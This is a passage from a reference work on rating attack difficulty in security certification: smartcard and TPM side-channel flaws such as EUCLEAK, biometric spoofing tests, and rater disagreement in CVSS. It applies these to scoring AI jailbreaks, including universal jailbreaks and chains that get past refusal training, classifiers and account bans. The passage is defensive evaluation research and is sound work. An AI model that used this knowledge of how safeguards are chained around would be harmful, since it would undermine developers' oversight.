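Lomne gives the pass mark for a TPM as 25 points, since TPMs normally claim AVA_VAN.4. By our calculation, the attack scores at most about 21, with 14 points for several experts working for more than four months with an ordinary computer and 7 for repeating the attack. Repeating it would take less than a day, because even a slower device that Moghimi and colleagues tested produced 385 signatures a minute.

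The chip should therefore have failed. Either the laboratory didn't test this function thoroughly or it tested the function and missed the leak. Outsiders can't tell which, because laboratories keep their test methods and results confidential. Janovsky and colleagues recommend automating at least some of the tests and publishing the results, so that others can repeat the tests.

STMicroelectronics acknowledged the report within two days and later supplied a new version of the chip. In September 2019, the researchers confirmed that this version was resistant to the attack. They had also found a similar leak in Intel's TPM, which runs as software on Intel's own chipsets, and recovered a key from 1,300 signatures in less than two minutes. Intel traced the problem to an outdated version of its cryptographic library and released a fix in November, nine months after the researchers reported it.

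### EUCLEAK: about 80 evaluations

The longest-lived of these flaws was also in an Infineon library. *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) showed that someone with brief physical access to a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to online accounts, could copy its secret key. As with TPM-FAIL, the time taken by one step of the signature calculation depended on a secret number. Roche measured that time from the chip's electromagnetic emissions.

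He estimates that the flaw existed for more than 14 years and went through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations, at AVA_VAN.4 for TPMs and AVA_VAN.5 for other chips. This count excludes passports and other products that relied on the chips' certificates.

Roche's paper has enough detail to score the attack on the smartcard table. The following is this reference's calculation, not Roche's or a laboratory's.

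| Factor | Roche's figures | Identification | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Two years with long pauses; then about an hour with the device and 24 hours of analysis | Over four months: 6 | Under a week: 4 |
| Expertise | A new attack, which others can then follow | Expert: 5 | Proficient: 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public documents and his own measurements | 0 | 0 |
| Access to the product | A few devices | 0 | 0 |
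| Equipment | Electromagnetic measuring equipment, from about €10,000 | Specialised: 3 | Specialised: 4 |
| Open samples | A similar card on public sale, not known to be a substitute | Restricted: 2 | Not applicable |
| **Sum** | | **16** | **10** |

The total of 26 is 5 points too low for AVA_VAN.5. A TPM with the same weakness would pass at AVA_VAN.4 by one point.

Raters could reasonably disagree about several of these scores. The attack needed both signal measurement and cryptography, so a rater might award 7 points for multiple experts. If repeating it also took an expert, the total would reach 30. Another rater could treat the €10,000 setup as standard equipment, give no points for the practice card, count less than four months of actual work and assume that software would shorten the analysis to an hour. The total would then be 18. The result at AVA_VAN.5 is the same throughout this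 range, but the result at AVA_VAN.4 depends on the total.

The practice card was a Feitian smartcard with a similar Infineon chip, which let Roche choose the keys and study how the library handled them. ENISA's rule on sibling products covers this kind of substitute. Once the attack worked on that card, Roche needed only 15 days to make it work on a YubiKey.

The reason the evaluators missed the flaw is less clear. Timing leaks were a standard concern, and Roche was surprised to find one in such a sensitive operation. But he knew of no earlier attack of this kind on the algorithm Infineon used, and he quotes a 2020 academic paper that said the algorithm was considered safe. Infineon had also disguised the secret number by multiplying it by a random number that turned out to be too short. The evaluators may have noticed the leak and decided that this protection was enough.

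The 80 evaluations weren't independent, which makes it less strange that they all missed the flaw. If they had been independent, each with a 5% chance of finding it, the chance that all of them missed it would have been less than 2%. Roche notes that a single laboratory, TÜVIT, carried out all of them, and that the same German agency, BSI, issued all but two of the certificates. A laboratory that has accepted a piece of code has little reason to evaluate it from scratch when the next chip uses it. Vendors also choose and pay their laboratories, which gives neither side much reason to change.

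Roche reported the flaw to the companies and to BSI and ANSSI on 19 April 2024. Yubico, which makes the YubiKey, confirmed within a week that the whole series was affected. It was already replacing Infineon's library with its own and released new firmware on 6 May. Owners can't update existing keys, however. Feitian replied that it had changed the card years earlier and that none of its current products was affected. Infineon would neither confirm nor deny that all its security chips had the flaw, but by late July it had a fix that used a longer random number.

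The two agencies acknowledged the report and met Roche to discuss it. On 3 July, while the flaw was still confidential, BSI issued a new certificate for one group of the affected chips, with all the cryptographic libraries removed from its scope. The certificate was accurate, but a buyer who looked only at the level would not have known that it no longer covered the flawed part.

A second team, specialists at the security company NCC Group, reproduced the attack on request in late 2024 (Kondziela, 2025, *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*). This confirms that others can follow the method, but it doesn't show that someone with only moderate skill could, which the exploitation score assumes.

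heise's *Yubikey cloning attack* reports that EUCLEAK has a CVSS score of 4.9 out of 10, which counts as medium. That is compatible with a failed rating at the highest certification level. A thief needs the device itself and may also need the owner's password, so most users face little risk. Roche himself recommends that people keep using their YubiKeys. But AVA_VAN.5 promises resistance to skilled attackers who have the chip in their hands, and the chip didn't provide it.

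### Gaps between certified parts

Some products fail even though each protection works as intended. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2008), Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson studied two certified, widely used PIN entry devices, the terminals where shop customers type their PINs. The devices were the Ingenico i3300 and the Dione Xtreme. The researchers found a cheap way to tap the line between the customer's card and the terminal, which carried card details and PINs. An attacker needed only basic technical skills.

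Most of the anti-tampering measures worked, but nobody had combined them to protect this line. A points table can't correct that kind of mistake, because evaluators have to notice a route through the whole device before they can score it. The attack took basic skills and cheap equipment, so it would probably have scored low if evaluators had noticed it.

A similar gap can occur when one company builds on another's certified component. Janovsky and colleagues discuss Minerva, another timing attack, which worked on the certified smartcard Athena IDProtect. The card used a certified library with two sets of functions, one secure and one fast. According to the library's documentation, the fast functions had no protection against some attacks of this type. The card's developer had probably used them by mistake. If so, the library's certificate was correct, and the card's evaluators should have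 caught the error.

Vendors can also make a product look stronger by narrowing what the laboratory evaluates. Janovsky and colleagues describe a certified network camera whose evaluation assumed that attackers could never connect anything to its local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the camera's network connection. The researchers also found that vendors sometimes dismissed newly discovered flaws as outside the evaluated scope and gave their reasons only in documents the public can't see.

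An AI developer could do the same by having testers attack only the chat interface, even though customers can also reach the model through other software.

### Ratings and time

The scoring system caused few of these failures. ROCA, TPM-FAIL and EUCLEAK all score below the level of attack resistance required for at least some of the certificates that the affected products held. Changing the weights for time or skill would not have helped, because the evaluators had no successful attack to score.

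Weights do matter once an attack is public. The EUCLEAK score of 26 includes points for Roche's months of original research, but that work no longer counts after the cut-off date under ENISA's rule on new types of attack. If an expert then needs two or three weeks to adapt the attack to another chip, as Roche did for the YubiKey, identification falls from 16 points to 13. The total falls to 23, and an unchanged TPM that had passed at AVA_VAN.4 would fail.

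A rating therefore needs a date and a description of what the evaluators tried. A red-team result on an AI model needs both too, and will probably go out of date sooner, since people can try a new jailbreak on a public model within minutes. But a developer can change its safeguards after release, which Yubico could not do for keys it had already sold.

Roche had less access to Infineon's library than its evaluators did, and he found the EUCLEAK flaw partly because he had no earlier evaluation to rely on. Repeated tests of AI models could miss flaws in the same way. If the same institute tests each new model from a developer and the safeguards share most of their design, five clean results may be worth little more than one. A test by a team that has never seen the safeguards would add more evidence than a sixth by the same people.

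## How the method fared on software and biometrics

Attack potential suits smartcards well because the product rarely changes and an attacker usually needs to have it in hand. AI models are more like phone software, which companies patch often and criminals attack over the internet. They also resemble fingerprint and face recognition systems, which use a trained classifier to decide whom to let in. Evaluators have tried attack potential on both kinds of product.

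### The smartcard table outside smartcards

In May 2026 O'Donoghue, who chairs GlobalPlatform's task force on attacks, complained that evaluators use the smartcard table on products it was never meant for, because few established alternatives exist.

Much of the table assumes a physical attack. The points it gives for the number of samples and for difficult packaging are irrelevant to an attack over a network. Companies also patch connected devices regularly, whereas many smartcards are hard or impossible to update.

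A successful attack on a phone also tends to do less damage than one on a smartcard. Smartcards often share a secret key, but a phone usually has its own keys, so losing them compromises only that phone unless the attacker can easily repeat the attack on others. A universal jailbreak is closer to the loss of a shared key, except that the developer can fix it for everyone at once.

GlobalPlatform still uses the smartcard table to certify chips for connected devices. Its *PSA Certified Attack Methods* (2025) drops the points for open samples and reserves the right to change the table if it proves unsuitable. Under its rule for attacks that succeed by chance, which would also be useful for jailbreaks, evaluators count the time an attacker needs for an even chance of success. A jailbreak that works on 5% of independent attempts reaches an even chance after 14 attempts, although the first success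 takes 20 on average.

### Four flaws in a phone

O'Donoghue illustrates the trouble with chains of flaws using an attack on Qualcomm's version of a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a phone's processor that handles secrets such as keys. The attack combined four flaws. He rates each flaw at 6 to 8 points for identification, since one expert with one phone and standard equipment could find it within a week or a month. The published table assigns 8 or 9 points to those facts.

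He gives no total for the chain. Adding the four scores would break GlobalPlatform's 2025 rules, under which evaluators work out each factor for the attack as a whole. If two steps take two days each, the attack takes four days, which is in the same time band as two days. The result for the phone depends greatly on which method a rater uses.

| | Each flaw takes a week | Each flaw takes a month |
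|---|---|---|
| Time for all four | Under a month: 3 | Over a month: 5 |
| Expertise | Expert: 5 | Expert: 5 |
| Equipment | Standard: 1 | Standard: 1 |
| **Identification, whole chain** | **9** | **11** |
| Four separate scores added together | 32 | 36 |

Under the official rule, finding the chain of flaws scores only 1 or 2 points more than finding one flaw. If a layman can then run the finished attack in under an hour on an ordinary computer, exploitation adds 2 points. The total is 11 to 13, which is below the lowest passing band for a smartcard. Yet O'Donoghue says that successful remote attacks on these environments are rare and that almost all of them need several flaws.

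Exploit chains are rare partly because a typical flaw only crashes the software, so an attacker may have to discard many before finding four that work together. Raters should count that time, but the smartcard table adds no points for time beyond four months. One expert with public information, a few phones and ordinary equipment can never score more than 12 for identification, however long the chain. The low total understates how hard the attack was to find, as it does for a reusable jailbreak prompt.

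Jailbreaks can form chains as well. An attacker may need one technique to get past the model's refusal training, another to get past the classifier and a third to avoid a ban. Raters who score the chain as a whole will avoid counting the same expert three times, but they will need a time scale on which the score keeps rising as the attack takes longer.

Raters also have to state where the attack chain begins. O'Donoghue's example assumes the attacker already controls one of the four programs allowed to communicate with the secure environment. GlobalPlatform makes a similar assumption for connected devices and gives no points for getting that far. The equivalent for an AI model might be starting with an account that has already passed an identity check, though passing that check could be the hardest part for some attackers.

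### Three levels of software attack

O'Donoghue proposes describing software attacks by what the attacker knows and does, without counting samples.

| Level | Attacker | Methods | Flaws within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Little expertise on the target, limited time | Public tools, basic automated testing | Obvious ones |
| Medium | Significant expertise, limited time | Home-made or adapted tools, more advanced automated testing | Those that require a good understanding of the software |
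| Advanced | High expertise, significant time | Deeper analysis, specially developed tools | Those that require a deep understanding |

These levels would be easy to adapt to jailbreaks. The low level would cover published techniques, much like FAR.AI's minimum standard, and the medium level would cover tools adapted to one developer's safeguards. But O'Donoghue doesn't say how long "limited" or "significant" time is, and AI agents could soon let beginners use some advanced methods.

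He also questions whether a rating should include conditions outside the attacker's control, such as whether the victim opens a file. Hijacking someone else's AI agent depends on such a condition, because the agent has to read the attacker's text, but an ordinary jailbreak has no victim to persuade.

### Laboratories and real attackers

A better table would not help evaluators find more attacks. In *The public domain and the CEM attack potential mismatch*, Ruiz Gualda (2009) told a Common Criteria conference in Norway that laboratories' resources are "unfortunately limited", while those of real attackers are unlimited. He also argued that real attackers are experts, whereas evaluators' expertise depends on the laboratory and the technology.

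He thought laboratories did better with products used in restricted environments, where outsiders struggle to get access or information. Laboratories find it hard to compete when anyone can obtain and study a product. The rules of the time added to the problem, because evaluators at AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 did not have to know about attacks described only in particular conference papers or detailed university theses, even though a criminal could read them.

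"Unlimited" is an exaggeration, since every criminal has a budget, but thousands of people with small budgets can together search for much longer than a laboratory with 25 days. Rating the attacker's effort instead of the laboratory's partly accounts for this. However, if the evaluators don't know of an easier version of an attack, they will overestimate the effort it takes, and the vendor may not have to fix the flaw.

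This criticism applies strongly to AI models that anyone can use. It is also one of the best arguments for giving testers privileges such as live classifier scores, which restore some of the advantage a laboratory loses when a product is public.

### Searching for attacks or following a list

Since 2022, Common Criteria has supported two approaches to evaluation, which ISO/IEC (2022) calls attack-based and specification-based. In an attack-based evaluation, evaluators study the product, look for possible flaws and devise their own tests. In a specification-based evaluation, they follow tests derived from a protection profile, a document that sets out the security requirements for a type of product.

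| | Attack-based | Specification-based |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the tests | The evaluators, during the evaluation | The profile's authors, beforehand |
| What the developer knows in advance | Some of the tests | All of the tests |
| When evaluators can test a new attack | As soon as they learn of it | After the authors add it to the profile |

The specification-based approach came out of the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, under which member countries accept each other's certificates. ISO/IEC explains that the organisations bearing the risk wanted suppliers to follow a test plan that those organisations had written or approved, rather than one left to evaluators and certification bodies.

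In 2014 the member countries also lowered the general limit on recognition from EAL4, which includes AVA_VAN.3, to EAL2, which includes only AVA_VAN.2. Except for products evaluated against jointly written profiles, countries no longer had to accept each other's findings that a product could resist anything stronger than a basic attacker. European countries continued to recognise higher levels among themselves.

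The main gain from using a fixed list of tests was repeatability. Two laboratories using the same list should reach the same verdict, and a buyer can compare products that have passed the same tests. Attack-based evaluation relies on shared concepts such as attack potential, and on certification bodies that keep laboratories' methods similar. These make the scores more consistent, but two laboratories can still look for vulnerabilities in different places.

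Specification-based evaluation removed much of the adversarial testing. Evaluators don't adapt their tests to what they find, or even to the programming language, although ISO/IEC points out that Python and C lead to different kinds of flaw. A developer can also prepare for a known list of tests without making the rest of the product any safer.

AI testers already use both fixed sets of attacks and experts who adapt their attacks. FAR.AI's fixed set of jailbreaks made models easy to compare, but it found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5. AISI's experts had found one. Even if the safeguards changed between the two tests, this is a good reason not to treat a pass on a fixed test as evidence that experts would fail.

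### Fake fingerprints and faces

The closest precedent for rating attacks on a learned classifier comes from biometrics. An attacker may show a phone's camera a photograph of the owner, or press a silicone copy of a fingerprint onto a sensor. The system has to reject fakes without rejecting too many real users, just as a jailbreak classifier has to let harmless questions through.

Tekampe, Merle and colleagues (2014) propose using both error rates and an attack-potential rating in *Description of metrics for the evaluation of vulnerabilities to direct attacks*, a report for a European research project. They explain that a success rate alone is not enough, because a system that recognises 99% of fakes may still be insecure if one "golden fake" works every time.

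They calculate error rates for genuine users, for impostors who make no effort to look like someone else, and for impostors with fakes. For an AI model, the corresponding groups are people with harmless questions, people who openly ask for something harmful, and people who use a jailbreak. The two kinds of impostor share a combined error rate:

combined rate = *ω* × (rate of accepting fakes) + (1 − *ω*) × (rate of accepting ordinary impostors)

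The weight *ω*, between 0 and 1, can represent the share of impostors expected to use fakes. It should be small at an airport gate, where staff are watching, and larger for a phone that a thief can attack in private. If a system accepts 1% of ordinary impostors and 20% of fakes, the combined rate is 1% when *ω* is 0 and 10.5% when *ω* is 0.5. Similarly, an AI developer could report a very low failure rate by testing mostly with openly harmful requests and few jailbreaks.

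International standards treat error rates and resistance to attack as separate measures. ISO/IEC's *Criteria and methodology for security evaluation of biometric systems* (2020) sets maximum error rates and minimum test sizes for functional testing. It then requires evaluators to attack the system with varied fakes and rate its resistance. Its worked examples of ratings, which DIN lists, range from a simple system that can't detect fakes to a fingerprint reader with advanced fake detection.

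### FIDO's levels and success rates

The FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets standards for logging in without passwords, combines the two measures more simply. Its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) sorts attacks into three levels based on Common Criteria's factors.

| Level | Time | Skill | Equipment | Example for faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Up to a day | Layman | Standard | Printed photo from social media |
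| B | Up to a week | Proficient | Standard or specialised | Paper mask, video of the person |
| C | Over a week | Expert | Specialised or bespoke | Silicone mask |

FIDO's levels don't depend on inside knowledge or access, because anyone can buy the products and study them. FIDO also doesn't separate identification from exploitation. The most demanding factor sets the level, rather than a sum of points, so an attack that needs an expert is Level C even if it takes an hour. This rule avoids arguments about how many points a week should count for, but it puts a layman's eight-day project in the same level as months of work by several experts.

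The laboratory chooses six kinds of Level A fake and eight kinds of Level B, and tailors four of the Level B kinds to the product's technology. It makes each kind for 15 people and tries every fake ten times, or 150 attempts per kind. To meet the stricter requirement, a product can accept each kind at most 7% of the time, or 10 times in 150. The looser requirement allows 15%. Laboratories don't test Level C, so a certificate is no evidence that a product can resist experts.

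For remote identity checks, which compare a selfie with an identity document, FIDO adds a limit of about 4% across all 2,100 attempts. That limit would be dangerous by itself, because if one kind of fake worked 84 times in 150 and the other thirteen never worked, the overall rate would be 4%, but an attacker who knew which kind to use would succeed 56% of the time. An average success rate over many jailbreaks can hide a very effective one in the same way, so testers should report the rate for each technique.

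Even the limit on each kind of fake doesn't rule out a golden fake, one that works on every try, because all ten permitted successes could come from that single fake.

To work out the risk, readers need both the success rate and the limit on repeated attempts. FIDO recommends that laboratories switch off this limit during testing, but a remote identity check in normal use must stop after five attempts. If attempts are independent, a fake that works 7% of the time will succeed at least once in five attempts about 30% of the time.

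### Grades that go out of date

An attack's level depends on which tools are available. FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2019) put software that imitates a particular person's voice at Level C, because it took skill, time and long recordings. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2023) still put it at Level C. By January 2025, FIDO rated cheap voice synthesisers that need only short recordings at Level B, and cheap software that animates a single photograph of a face at Level A.

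Before this change, when synthetic voices were at Level C, FIDO's certification tests did not include them, so a voice recognition product could pass without being tested against a type of attack that was getting easier every year. The 2025 edition grades human voice impersonators as Level B in its summary table but Level C in its detailed list, so whether they belong in the test depends on which of the two the laboratory follows.

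### Injected video

The attacks in the FIDO Alliance's tests take place in front of the camera. But in a remote identity check, attackers use their own phones or computers and can feed in a fake video without using the camera. For these injection attacks, FIDO requires only that vendors document their protections and that laboratories check the documents.

ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), an early draft of an international standard, has a full points table based on the smartcard one. It keeps separate scores for finding and repeating an attack, but replaces the number of samples with a general measure of access. It adds factors for how hard it is to obtain the victim's face or voice and for whether anyone is watching.

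Suppose a proficient attacker spends four days learning to inject a fake video made from public photographs, using ordinary equipment and no inside information. That scores 3 points for time and 2 for skill. Repeating the attack on another victim takes someone equally skilled less than a day, which scores another 3 points for time and 2 for skill. The total is 10, just enough for the basic band. If a trained operator watches each check remotely, the attack gains 5 points. If the attacker also has to meet each victim to record them, it gains another 8 and moves up to the enhanced-basic band.

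The factor for whether the attacker is being watched is a useful precedent for AI models, whose developers monitor conversations but don't see the person typing. The draft also shows that a committee can adapt the smartcard table to a new kind of target without starting over.

The ISO/IEC draft's pass rule is much stricter than FIDO's. A product fails if evaluators find one attack at or below the claimed level and reproduce it at least once, whatever its success rate. This rule would catch a golden fake, while FIDO's rates are better for comparing products. The draft also requires at least 300 attempts by legitimate users and recommends that the system wrongly reject no more than 15% of them, so a vendor can't pass by rejecting nearly everyone.

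ISO/IEC plans to publish the standard in 2027. Meanwhile, the testing laboratory iBeta has begun offering injection tests based on a European specification, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026).

### Frequent updates and remote attacks

A 7% success rate may be tolerable for a face check that allows five tries, but it would be far too high for a jailbreak, because an attacker can keep trying from new accounts and share whatever works. A biometric attacker also has to make a new fake face or fingerprint for each victim, while a universal jailbreak takes little or no extra work for each new user. An AI test that uses FIDO's format should therefore set much lower limits, based on how many attempts an attacker can make before being banned.

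A fixed list of tests is more valuable for AI models than for smartcards because the models are updated frequently. After each change to a model, a developer can run thousands of known jailbreaks automatically and see whether any work again. Experts need days or weeks for an open-ended search, so they can't repeat it for every update. They could search whenever the safeguards change substantially, then add what they find to the list.

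Someone other than the developer should keep part of that list secret from the developer. FIDO's laboratories give vendors the recipes for the fakes used in testing well before the tests, which is fairly safe when a vendor would have to redesign a sensor to exploit them. An AI developer could train a classifier on the exact test prompts within days, and the model would pass without being any harder to jailbreak in other ways.

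## Who assigns the points, and whether raters agree

Even with a points table, someone has to decide how much skill, time or equipment an attack takes. In smartcard certification, the laboratory first proposes a value for each factor and gives its reasons in a technical report to the certification body. The developer can challenge any value before certification. If discussion doesn't produce agreement, ENISA's rules let the certification body decide.

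The scheme publishes a certification report and the product's security target but keeps the laboratory's technical report confidential, as Patel explains in *SoK* (2026), drawing on experience as an evaluator at an accredited US laboratory. A buyer can therefore learn that a product passed, but not how narrowly, or whether the developer got a score raised by arguing for it.

### Laboratories that depend on their clients

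Governments once did this work themselves. A 1970 report for the US Department of Defense recommended that technical experts acting for the responsible authority test computers that handled classified information. The National Security Agency later evaluated products under the standard that followed. According to Anderson and Fuloria, in *Certification and Evaluation*, a vendor needed a government sponsor to enter the process, and an evaluation often took two or three years, so certified products lagged well behind the market.

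Common Criteria moved most evaluations to commercial laboratories, which the vendor chooses and pays. *How Certification Systems Fail* (Murdoch, Bond and Anderson, 2012) calls this a clear conflict of interest, because vendors will prefer a laboratory that asks fewer questions or finishes faster.

The conflict probably affects the search for attacks more than the scoring. A standard can prescribe functional tests step by step, but not how to find an unknown flaw. Patel argues that the depth of the search therefore depends on the evaluator's skill, curiosity and remaining time, and that commercial pressure can influence it. A laboratory that scores a known attack too generously has to defend the score to the certification body, whereas a laboratory that never looks for the attack has no score to defend.

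Certification has several safeguards against this. ENISA's *Minimum ITSEF requirements for security evaluations of smart cards and similar devices* (2024) sets out the skills, equipment and methods that an accredited laboratory must have. The certification body reviews each evaluation, and *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* requires certification bodies to assess one another. Shared example scores, such as those from the expert group JHAS, also leave a laboratory less room to score a familiar attack generously.

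A laboratory can at worst lose its licence to evaluate products, but Murdoch and colleagues knew of none that had. Laboratories with high standards complained that they had lost business as a result. Anderson and Fuloria describe why a government might hesitate to act. In the late 1990s, Britain and Germany objected that French proposals for digital tachographs, which record lorry drivers' time at the wheel, were insecure. The French wrote a protection profile that suited their own industry and had an English laboratory evaluate it. Britain could then either accept the proposals or cast doubt on its own laboratories, and it accepted them. This evidence predates the EU's current scheme, which may be stricter.

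Sometimes nobody reviews the laboratory's work. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson tapped PIN terminals that vendors had advertised as having passed a Common Criteria evaluation. A licensed laboratory had evaluated the terminals, but no certification body had taken part. APACS, the British banks' trade association, ran the scheme and kept the results and the laboratory's name confidential. According to Anderson and Fuloria, tampering with one terminal was supposed to cost at least $25,000, but Murdoch and colleagues needed only a small hole in the case and a paperclip. GCHQ, the agency responsible for Common Criteria in Britain, disclaimed responsibility because the terminals were "evaluated" and not "certified".

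In most outside tests of AI models, the developer hires a firm and publishes a summary of the firm's findings, and no third party checks the work.

### Ratings of attacks on cars

There are no published figures on how often raters in smartcard certification agree. A simple experiment could measure this by having several laboratories independently score the same description of an attack. Years of shared examples and discussion have probably brought the laboratories' scores closer together, but outsiders can't tell how close.

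The car industry has published more about its difficulties with points ratings. Its security standard, ISO/SAE 21434, includes a points table derived from Common Criteria's general one. The standard converts the total into a "feasibility" rating, with fewer points meaning higher feasibility. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) describes the first months of using the standard at a car-parts supplier. According to a summary in *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (Breier and Hou, 2026), the points method gave inconsistent results that often didn't reflect reality, and analysts understood the window of opportunity very differently. These findings come from practitioners' experience rather than a controlled test.

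Breier and Hou show how much a rating can change when the attack stays the same. In their example, an attacker uses an electromagnetic pulse to disrupt the check that stops a car's computer from running altered software.

| Assumed attacker | Time | Expertise | Equipment | Window of opportunity | Total | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first to work out the attack, with unlimited access | 17 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 27 | Very low |
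| Someone repeating a published attack on their own car | 1 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 11 | High |
| The same, working in a garage | 1 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 15 | Medium |
| The same, secretly attacking a stranger's car | 1 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 21 | Low |

The table shows that two analysts could agree on every technical fact and still give opposite ratings because they imagined different attackers. Smartcard raters avoid much of this problem by scoring identification and exploitation separately, which the car standard doesn't do. Breier and Hou chose all the table's values themselves, so it doesn't show how often analysts disagree.

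The standard also offers two simpler methods, and raters using them can hardly disagree about a physical attack. One rates every attack that requires physical access as very low. The other multiplies 8.22 by four numbers taken from CVSS and rates any result up to 1.05 as very low. For a physical attack, the first number is 0.20 and the others are at most 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85, so the result is at most about 0.91. Raters agree because neither method separates easy physical attacks from hard ones. Both give an unprotected debugging port that exposes a key shared by a whole fleet the same rating as a key inside a tested security chip.

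### Studies of CVSS scores

Researchers have studied agreement on CVSS scores much more thoroughly. In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to rate written descriptions of flaws. They split eight flaws between two groups, so each person rated four. They focused their analysis on three of the eight judgements that make up a score: where an attacker has to be, whether a victim has to do something, and whether the damage spreads beyond the flawed component.

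| Judgement | Answers | Agreement coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Is a Chrome flaw that a malicious download triggers a network or a local attack? | About 70% network, 30% local | 0.33 |
| Is an Acrobat flaw that a malicious PDF triggers a network or a local attack? | About 60% local, 40% network | 0.21 |
| Does the victim have to act if the attacker needs them to click a malicious link? | 76% yes | 0.25 |
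| Does the victim have to act if the malicious code is already on a page they visit? | 58% yes | 0.02 |
| Does the damage spread beyond the component? (five flaws) | About 60% no, 40% yes | 0.04 to 0.08 |

A coefficient of 1 means perfect agreement, and Wunder and colleagues call anything up to 0.20 very poor. On the last question, one participant said that asking ten people for their opinion was like getting "10 coin tosses".

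These figures probably overstate disagreement over CVSS as a whole, because the researchers chose judgements that specialists had told them were troublesome. An earlier study by Holm and Afridi, which Wunder and colleagues summarise, used mostly flaws picked at random. Even so, 38% of its participants' ratings fell into a different severity class from the one in the US government's vulnerability database.

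Participants were also inconsistent with their own earlier ratings. Nine months later, 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% changed the severity of at least one. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 27 went up and 24 went down, which suggests that the participants were inconsistent rather than growing stricter or more lenient. In a smaller exercise, *The Generation of Security Scoring Systems Leveraging Human Expert Opinion* (2021) had three computer security researchers compare 65 common combinations of CVSS values in three sessions each. About 11% of the relationships between combinations were inconsistent across the same researcher's sessions.

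In a study by Wunder and colleagues, years of experience with CVSS made no difference to how often participants' answers matched the official guidance. Consulting the guidance while rating helped, but about 30% of participants had never read it. One participant chose an answer arbitrarily to lower the score to a level that felt right. A rater could do the same with attack potential by deciding that a product deserves to pass and then choosing a rating that adds the missing point.

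A CVSS rating typically takes five minutes, while a certification laboratory studies a product for weeks and has to justify each value to a reviewer. The CVSS results therefore can't be used to estimate how often laboratories disagree. They do show that experience alone doesn't make raters consistent, so a group of AI red-teamers shouldn't assume that it will.

*Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a study of threats to a protocol that lets AI agents make payments, found much better agreement. Its eight raters rated 25 threats with AIVSS, the scoring system that OWASP is developing for AI. When two people rated the same threat, they chose the same severity band 92% of the time. Their ratings matched the original rater's in 111 of 120 cases.

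The raters practised on two examples first, and the questionnaire fixed which version of the system each threat applied to. Both steps remove common causes of disagreement and would be easy to copy when rating jailbreaks. But the 92% agreement isn't corrected for chance. If nine in ten ratings fell into one band and the rest into another, two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree 82% of the time. Broad bands can also hide disagreement about the individual factors. A study of jailbreak ratings should therefore report agreement on each factor as well as on the band, and include many cases near the boundaries between bands.

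### The objection to adding points

Even if raters agreed on every level, adding the points would be questionable. The levels of a factor are ordered (an expert is more skilled than a proficient attacker), but a sum also requires the distances between levels to be meaningful and comparable across factors. On the smartcard table, an attack gets 3 more points for identification if it needs an expert instead of a proficient attacker, and also if it takes three weeks instead of half an hour, but nobody has shown that these are equal obstacles.

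Suppose one attack takes an expert half an hour, another takes a proficient attacker three weeks, and they are otherwise identical. Each scores 5 points for time and expertise together. The first would look harder than the second if the table gave experts 6 points, and easier if it gave them 4. Both changes keep the expertise levels in the same order, so the order alone doesn't determine which attack is harder.

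Small differences also matter too much near a pass mark. In a hypothetical case, a laboratory has recovered part of a smartcard's key and extrapolates that finding the whole attack would take 118 days. The developer estimates 125 days from its own measurements.

| | Laboratory: 118 days | Developer: 125 days |
|---|---|---|
| Identification time | Over a month: 5 | Over four months: 6 |
| Rest of identification: expert 5, sensitive information 4, under 30 cards 1, specialised equipment 3 | 13 | 13 |
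| Exploitation: under a month 6, proficient 2, specialised equipment 4 | 12 | 12 |
| **Total** | **30** | **31** |
| **Result at AVA_VAN.5** | **Fail** | **Pass** |

The time scale stops at four months, so another two years of work would add no points, even though one extra week turns a fail into a pass.

The same error does not change the verdict when scores are further from the pass mark. If two laboratories are each equally likely to give an attack 29, 30 or 31 points, they will reach different verdicts 44% of the time. If they are equally likely to give it 26, 27 or 28, they will always agree that the card fails at the highest level. Close cases may be common, since chip designers know the pass mark and have little commercial reason to exceed it by much.

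Breier and Hou compare some attacks without adding up their scores. In their terms, one attack "dominates" another if it can do at least as much damage and needs no higher level on any of the five factors. The dominated attack can be ignored until someone blocks the dominant one. For example, there is little point in testing whether an attacker could work out a key from a chip's power consumption if an open port reveals the same key.

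This comparison needs no weights, but it often leaves two attacks unranked. For example, neither of the two jailbreaks that scored 11 points earlier in this reference dominates the other, because one is a prompt that is hard to find but trivial to copy, and the other is a conversation that is easier to find but harder to repeat. Breier and a co-author previously concluded, from work on machine-learning models for automated driving, that an attacker's effort can't be expressed as a single value.

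The best reply is that the total is a convention. The smartcard industry group tested its table on standard attacks, so the weights reflect a shared judgement about which known attacks are harder. A certificate needs a pass mark, and some products will fall just below it wherever it is set. Without a table, raters would still trade time against skill, but each would do it privately and differently. Critics cited by Wunder and colleagues make a similar objection to CVSS, saying its formula lacks an empirical or theoretical justification, but most of the study's participants still found CVSS useful.

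This argument supports using the smartcard table well for attacks like those in the original set, but it does little to justify using the same weights for jailbreaks, because nobody has calibrated them on known jailbreaks. Until someone does, the levels for each factor are more trustworthy than their sum.

### Candidates for an independent judge

Developers now grade most reports of jailbreaks in their own models. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, object in AI Frontiers that developers have a reason to understate severity, since they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Researchers often can't see the grading criteria. OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes for weapons-related jailbreaks also require confidentiality agreements, so it is hard for researchers who disagree with a grade to get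 a second opinion.

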